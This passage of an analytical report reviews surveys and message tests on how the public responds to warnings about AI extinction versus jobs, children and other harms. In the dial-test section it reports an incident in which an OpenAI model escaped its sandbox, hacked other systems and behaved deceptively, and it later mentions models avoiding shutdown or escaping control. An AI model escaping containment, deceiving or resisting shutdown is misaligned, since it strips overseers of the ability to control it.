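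- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Most people agree that A is best and C is worst, including 83% of the Britons who answered this version. The researchers wanted to know whether people see a greater difference between A and B than between B and C. In a world of eight billion people, B kills 6.4 billion, and C kills the other 1.6 billion as well. If only these deaths matter, the first difference is four times as great as the second. But humanity could recover from B, while C would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Parfit thought this made the second difference greater, and predicted that most people would disagree.

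He was right about most people. Among Britons who ranked A best and C worst, only 23% thought the step from B to C was greater than the step from A to B. Schubert and colleagues describe this minority as finding extinction "uniquely bad". They also randomly assigned other participants to altered versions of the question, and later repeated the study in the United States.

| Version | Britain | United States |
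|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people infertile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and infertility versions suggest that people usually focus on the victims. When the catastrophe kills no humans, more people notice that a species would end. The infertility result in the United States could be chance, however. Reminding people that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived, but would have no future if everyone died, worked at least as well as either version, even though people could have worked out most of this themselves.

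The percentages leave out people who gave a different ranking at the start, and slightly more people did so after reading the reminder. The differences remain when those people are included. Among all the British participants, 19% found extinction uniquely bad in the original version, 39% after the reminder and 67% in the version with the happy future.

These answers don't mean people are indifferent to extinction. In a separate study of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad, and participants' average rating of the need to prevent it was 6 out of 7.

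Participants recruited through the effective altruism newsletter and online groups for people who want to reduce existential risk answered differently. Among 28 who considered existential risk the most important cause and saw the original question, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even without the reminder.

### The choice between "extinction" and "catastrophe"

The gap between 86% and 23% suggests that advocates may overestimate what the word "extinction" adds for other people. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 3% chance that AI will kill 80% of humanity and a further 1% chance that it will kill everyone. If she counts only the deaths of people alive today, the expected toll is

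0.03 × 6.4 billion + 0.01 × 8 billion = 272 million.

Extinction accounts for 80 million of these, less than a third, so a warning about extinction alone would leave out most of what she has reason to fear. A longtermist who expects 10^15 future people would attribute almost all of the loss to the 1% chance of extinction, and would naturally want to talk about that.

For most audiences, then, a warning about a catastrophe that could kill billions might be nearly as alarming as one about extinction, and it would be easier to believe because it covers more possibilities. But Schubert and colleagues compared outcomes rather than wording, and their questions didn't mention AI. They also told people exactly how many would die. Someone who hears only that AI could cause "a catastrophe" may think of something far milder than the death of 80% of humanity, such as a power cut or a stock-market crash.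 A writer who avoids the word "extinction" would probably need to describe the catastrophe to keep the warning as serious.

A writer who keeps the word "extinction" could explain what makes extinction different. In both countries, a reminder about humanity's future that was only a few sentences long roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. This is compatible with the public's low ratings of longtermism, because people only had to notice that humanity would have no future, not make the distant future a key moral priority.

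Schubert and colleagues found that most people see extinction as only somewhat worse than a catastrophe with survivors. They published these results three years before FTX collapsed, so the scandal can't have caused this view.

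## Tests of which AI warnings people say would move them to act

An article about extinction can make people more worried without getting them to sign a petition or write to a politician. When researchers have compared how likely different AI warnings are to make people act, extinction has come last, behind subjects such as jobs, children and the environment. On current evidence, it is a poor opening for a mass campaign. But a message that comes last can still persuade people, and most of these tests come from groups that were planning their own campaigns.

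### Eighteen messages on six themes

The Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, wants to turn public unease about AI into pressure for regulation. To find out which warnings might do this, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. They wanted to know what would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. The messages were similar in length, with three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

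| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Second, with the most consistent scores | People aged 65 and over; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Below average | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Below average | People aged 35 to 44 |
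| Existential risk | Last | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth |

The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the paper's results most groups ranked it last or second to last, and the youngest adults ranked it above two other themes. If the sample matched the population, only about 120 respondents were that young, so their ranking could easily be due to chance.

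Warnings about weapons of mass destruction came third. An AI-assisted attack with such weapons could be a global catastrophe, so the test doesn't show that people are unmoved by very large disasters. They may respond better when a warning names a weapon they have heard of. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about world security raised this theme's scores that month.

### How MaxDiff scores work

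Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. The simplest way to score a message is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

Fifteen questions with four messages each make 60 showings per person. Each of the 18 messages therefore appears 60 / 18 ≈ 3.3 times per person, or about 3,540 times across the whole sample. Suppose that people picked one message about jobs as the most compelling 1,240 times and as the least compelling 530 times. Its score would be

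(1,240 − 530) / 3,540 ≈ +0.20.

A message would score +1 if people always picked it as the most compelling, and −1 if they always picked it as the least compelling. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero. If some messages score above zero, others must score below it, even if people find all of them compelling.

A negative score therefore means a message was less compelling than the others, not that it was worse than saying nothing. Suppose 5% of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, and four messages would raise this to 10%, 20%, 25% and 30%. People shown all four would probably pick the first as the least compelling, and it could score close to −1 even though it would double the number of signatures. To find out whether warnings of extinction put people off, the researchers would have needed a group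 that saw no message.

Average scores can also be a poor guide for a campaign that needs only a few committed supporters. A message that people pick as the most compelling 20% of the time and the least compelling 45% of the time scores −0.25, while one that they pick as the most compelling 10% of the time and the least compelling 10% of the time scores zero. The first message might recruit more activists, because people picked it as the most compelling twice as often.

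### What the ranking leaves open

Each message was shown so many times that sampling error in the overall scores is small, probably no more than about 0.04 in either direction. The bigger uncertainty is whether three messages can represent a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," scored so low that the theme's average would have risen to zero without it. Three different messages about extinction might also have scored higher.

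The messages also used different tactics, including stating a risk, appealing to consensus and telling a story. In messages about jobs and children, stating the risk worked best. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that tangible warnings work better than appeals to what other people think. That may be too general, given the four studies of about 55,000 Americans described in Boston College's *Mobilizing action* (2026). Participants were especially willing to act on environmental, health and technology crises when both scientists and ordinary citizens backed a solution. A consensus behind a solution may persuade people more than a consensus that there is a problem.

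People's predictions of their own behaviour are also unreliable, which is a particular problem for the winning theme, jobs. People in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. Someone like this might pick a message about jobs every time and never contact a politician.

Seismic Foundation also had a stake in the result. Three months before the test, its *On the razor's edge*, a press release for an earlier survey, announced that the public was ready to mobilise and named families, relationships, jobs and mental health as the reasons people cared about AI. The researchers then wrote both the messages they expected to win and the ones they expected to lose. The test would be more convincing if people who campaign on extinction had written the extinction messages, though the researchers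 didn't necessarily rig it.

### Three explanations from psychology

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why warnings of extinction fail to move people. One comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and defensive, so they cling to what they already believe. On this view, a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention and then makes them push the thought away.

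People also underestimate exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every four months grows 512-fold in three years, and few people would guess anything close to that. Some arguments for acting quickly depend on AI systems speeding up the development of their successors, so listeners who expect steady progress may find the scenario unrealistic.

The last explanation is that people engage more readily with information they can relate to themselves. A parent can imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* help people picture one, but also make it seem like fiction.

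The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI, and their own results fit some better than others. If fear of death weakens a message, it should also have hurt the messages about weapons of mass destruction, which did moderately well. Personal relevance fits better, but people without children ranked the children theme second, and people over 65, many of them retired, responded strongly to messages about jobs. They may have been thinking of their families, or of harms they could easily picture. Exponential growth matters more for a forecast of fast progress than for a one-sentence warning.

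A simpler explanation is that people don't believe AI will cause extinction. Nearly a quarter of those who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction gave Rethink Priorities this reason. People have little reason to sign a petition against something they don't expect to happen, whether or not they are afraid of death.

Nuclear war is a difficult case for the theory because it also threatens almost everyone, yet the 1983 television film *The Day After* helped mobilise people against it. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, extinction from AI is hard to campaign on because AI has not yet caused anything like it, and a serious incident could change that.

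### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

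The trial was stronger than Seismic's test because it assigned people at random and recorded something they did. Extinction came last in both tests, which used different methods in different countries. Jobs came first in Seismic's test in the United States but well behind the environment in the British trial. Seismic didn't test any environmental messages, so its results can't show whether jobs would have ranked above them.

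The top harm scored exactly 100 on the index, which suggests that the researchers scaled the other harms against it. If so, the scores show the order of the harms but not how far apart they were in practice. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. The petition figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the rest.

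*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the project's funding application on Manifund, planned eight groups. If the trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people. With roughly a quarter of them signing, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points between two groups. A smaller difference could still matter to a campaign that reaches millions. The application also lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the organisation's donors. This is relevant because environmental harms came first, though preregistration limits how far a preference for that result could have shaped the analysis.

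According to the essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when the harm was already happening and when they were concerned for others, especially those they felt responsible for. This would help explain the results for the environment. A resident can be angry at a company that plans a data centre nearby, while extinction by a future machine has no obvious culprit yet. But angry people may have been more willing to act before they read anything, so the link doesn't prove that making people angrier would produce more signatures.

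### A real incident instead of a famous name

The research company Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests in July and August 2026 to try to make AI catastrophe more believable. A dial test is a kind of focus group in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script. Engagious tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in separate groups (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

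Both scripts began with problems people already worried about, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks and regulation. In July, the argument for taking catastrophic risks seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

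This result is more consistent with disbelief than with fear of death. If participants had been refusing to think about their own deaths, a true story about hacking should not have helped much. The result also suggests that the messenger matters, since the well-known names in the July script had little effect on half the audience. The 2023 statement on extinction relied heavily on such names.

But these were small discussions, and Engagious gives no scores or group sizes. It also changed several things between rounds. In the August script, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the weak claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made listeners more receptive.

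### Loss of control compared with extinction

The Hugging Face story is about losing control of an AI system, and it alarmed people even though no one died. Polls also suggest that control is a popular theme. In its June 2026 survey of likely voters, the AI Policy Institute found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. An off switch is easy to support because it requires nothing of the respondent and sounds like ordinary safety equipment.

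No published message test seems to have compared loss of control directly with extinction. The closest substitutes compare messages for and against caution. Safe to Say, a service that tests wording for AI advocates, lists a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Statements favouring safety beat statements favouring innovation by at least five to one on every question. This shows a strong preference for caution, but not which danger makes people cautious. Safe to Say's own tests use simulated audiences, so they can help writers discard bad drafts but can't show which danger matters more to real people.

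People may also mean different things by "control". In Seismic's focus groups, members of one segment who were worried about their jobs saw AI as part of a wider loss of control, and some complained that rich people were forcing the technology on everyone. Someone who agrees that "we are losing control of AI" could be thinking of a machine that people can't switch off or an employer who ignores them. The phrase may be popular partly because it covers both. Its breadth helps a coalition form, but it could leave politicians unsure what voters want them to do.

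### How much AI matters to people

Seismic's case for emphasizing everyday harms starts with how highly people rank AI among other problems. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and some other problems. But 60% were concerned that AI would disrupt relationships and 57% that it would affect jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people care about AI mainly through its effects on other things they care about.

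AI may have risen among people's concerns since then. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports on a 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covers an October survey by Chapman University in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change.

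Neither question asked what people would vote on. In the poll of registered voters that Jain reported in mid-2026, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The poll suggests that fear of extinction does little to change this. Its figures imply that only about 7% of the voters who thought extinction by AI likely (2 in 27) gave AI a high priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73).

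This is the best evidence for Seismic's view that concern about extinction doesn't automatically become political pressure. Some of these voters may have called extinction "likely" without much thought, and others may doubt that politicians can prevent it. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) of 80,000 Hours, who fears an AI catastrophe and is on the other side of the dispute, makes a similar diagnosis. He thinks large majorities already want more careful development but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. Its importance to voters could still grow. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that 74% of likely voters expect AI to become a more important political issue than it is now.

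### From everyday harms to rules against catastrophe

If people mobilise over AI's effects on jobs and children, they may win laws that do nothing about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues think such campaigns could still help reduce that risk. Public anger about teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots might lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda.

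The LessWrong essay gives a British example. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the way Instagram's algorithm had promoted harmful content. The Online Safety Act that eventually followed covers much more than his original complaint, and ministers keep adding to it. But the essay says its "least proven claim" is that such laws overlap with protection from the most dangerous AI systems.

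A regulator with the legal power to inspect AI models, and staff who know how, could probably apply both to more than one danger. But the tests would have to be different, since checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm doesn't reveal whether a model can avoid being shut down. A child-safety law can concentrate on products because chatbots harm children after a company releases them, but an AI system could escape control while it is still inside the company, before a law about products applies.

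Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the spillover isn't guaranteed. Campaigns could end with age limits or parental controls that calm the public but change nothing else. They could also provoke the industry into portraying concern about AI as a moral panic. The researchers say advocates would have to deliberately link each everyday harm to broader rules.

In the July dial tests, participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals in its recommended script include government tests of AI systems, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents and a "kill switch". If people already support such rules, campaigners can ask for them openly instead of hoping that a child-safety law will be expanded to include them. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general than of these specific measures, so it may help a message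 more to name a specific measure than to name the danger.

This support is different from the mobilisation that Seismic wants. A legislator who already favours safety tests may need only a poll showing that voters won't punish her for it, but one who faces heavy lobbying may need hundreds of angry letters. A warning about extinction could be strong enough to produce that poll result but too weak to prompt the letters.

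### Replies from people who campaign on extinction

Organisations that campaign on extinction think the public is largely unaware of their message and has not rejected it. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, blamed a "massive awareness gap" in an interview with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. ControlAI now pays video creators to reach everyone else, and one episode of the programme *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million views.

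This weakens Seismic's argument that three years of publicity failed to produce a movement, since much of the effort was never meant to produce one. Trippenbach and colleagues also rely on Google searches, which show little interest in "AI extinction" and almost none in "AI regulation" until news of chatbot-related suicides in August 2025. They acknowledge that searches are a poor guide to lasting engagement, but video views are no better. If lack of awareness were the main obstacle, political action should follow as more people hear about the danger. Far more Americans now think of AI as a possible cause of extinction than in 2022, but no mass movement has followed.

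PauseAI, which organises volunteers in several countries, thinks organisation is what's missing. Whatever people think of a group's message, they can't join a local chapter if there isn't one. In PauseAI's case for more funding, da Rui and Fournes describe building a civic movement as a valuable and "badly neglected" way to reduce catastrophic risk. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders also find the field small. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), a report for Social Change Lab, estimates that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding.

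Talking about extinction can also work on audiences that choose to listen. Kestin and Soares report that after the Harvard event on Nate Soares's book, 96% of those who answered the survey agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority. The LessWrong essay, which opposes leading with extinction in public campaigns, credits ControlAI's three-person team with persuading over a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. Unlike a leaflet, a meeting with a legislator allows time for questions.

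Campaigners can also warn about more than one danger. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments give little reason to think that hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab recommends learning from climate activists, whose movement combined groups with different strategies and tactics. The article adds that these activists made a global problem tangible by tying it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution.

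The LessWrong essay contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition of over 1,800 signatures against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, and the march wasn't purely about extinction. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, which campaigns on the harms AI already causes, and says the two groups were represented in equal numbers.
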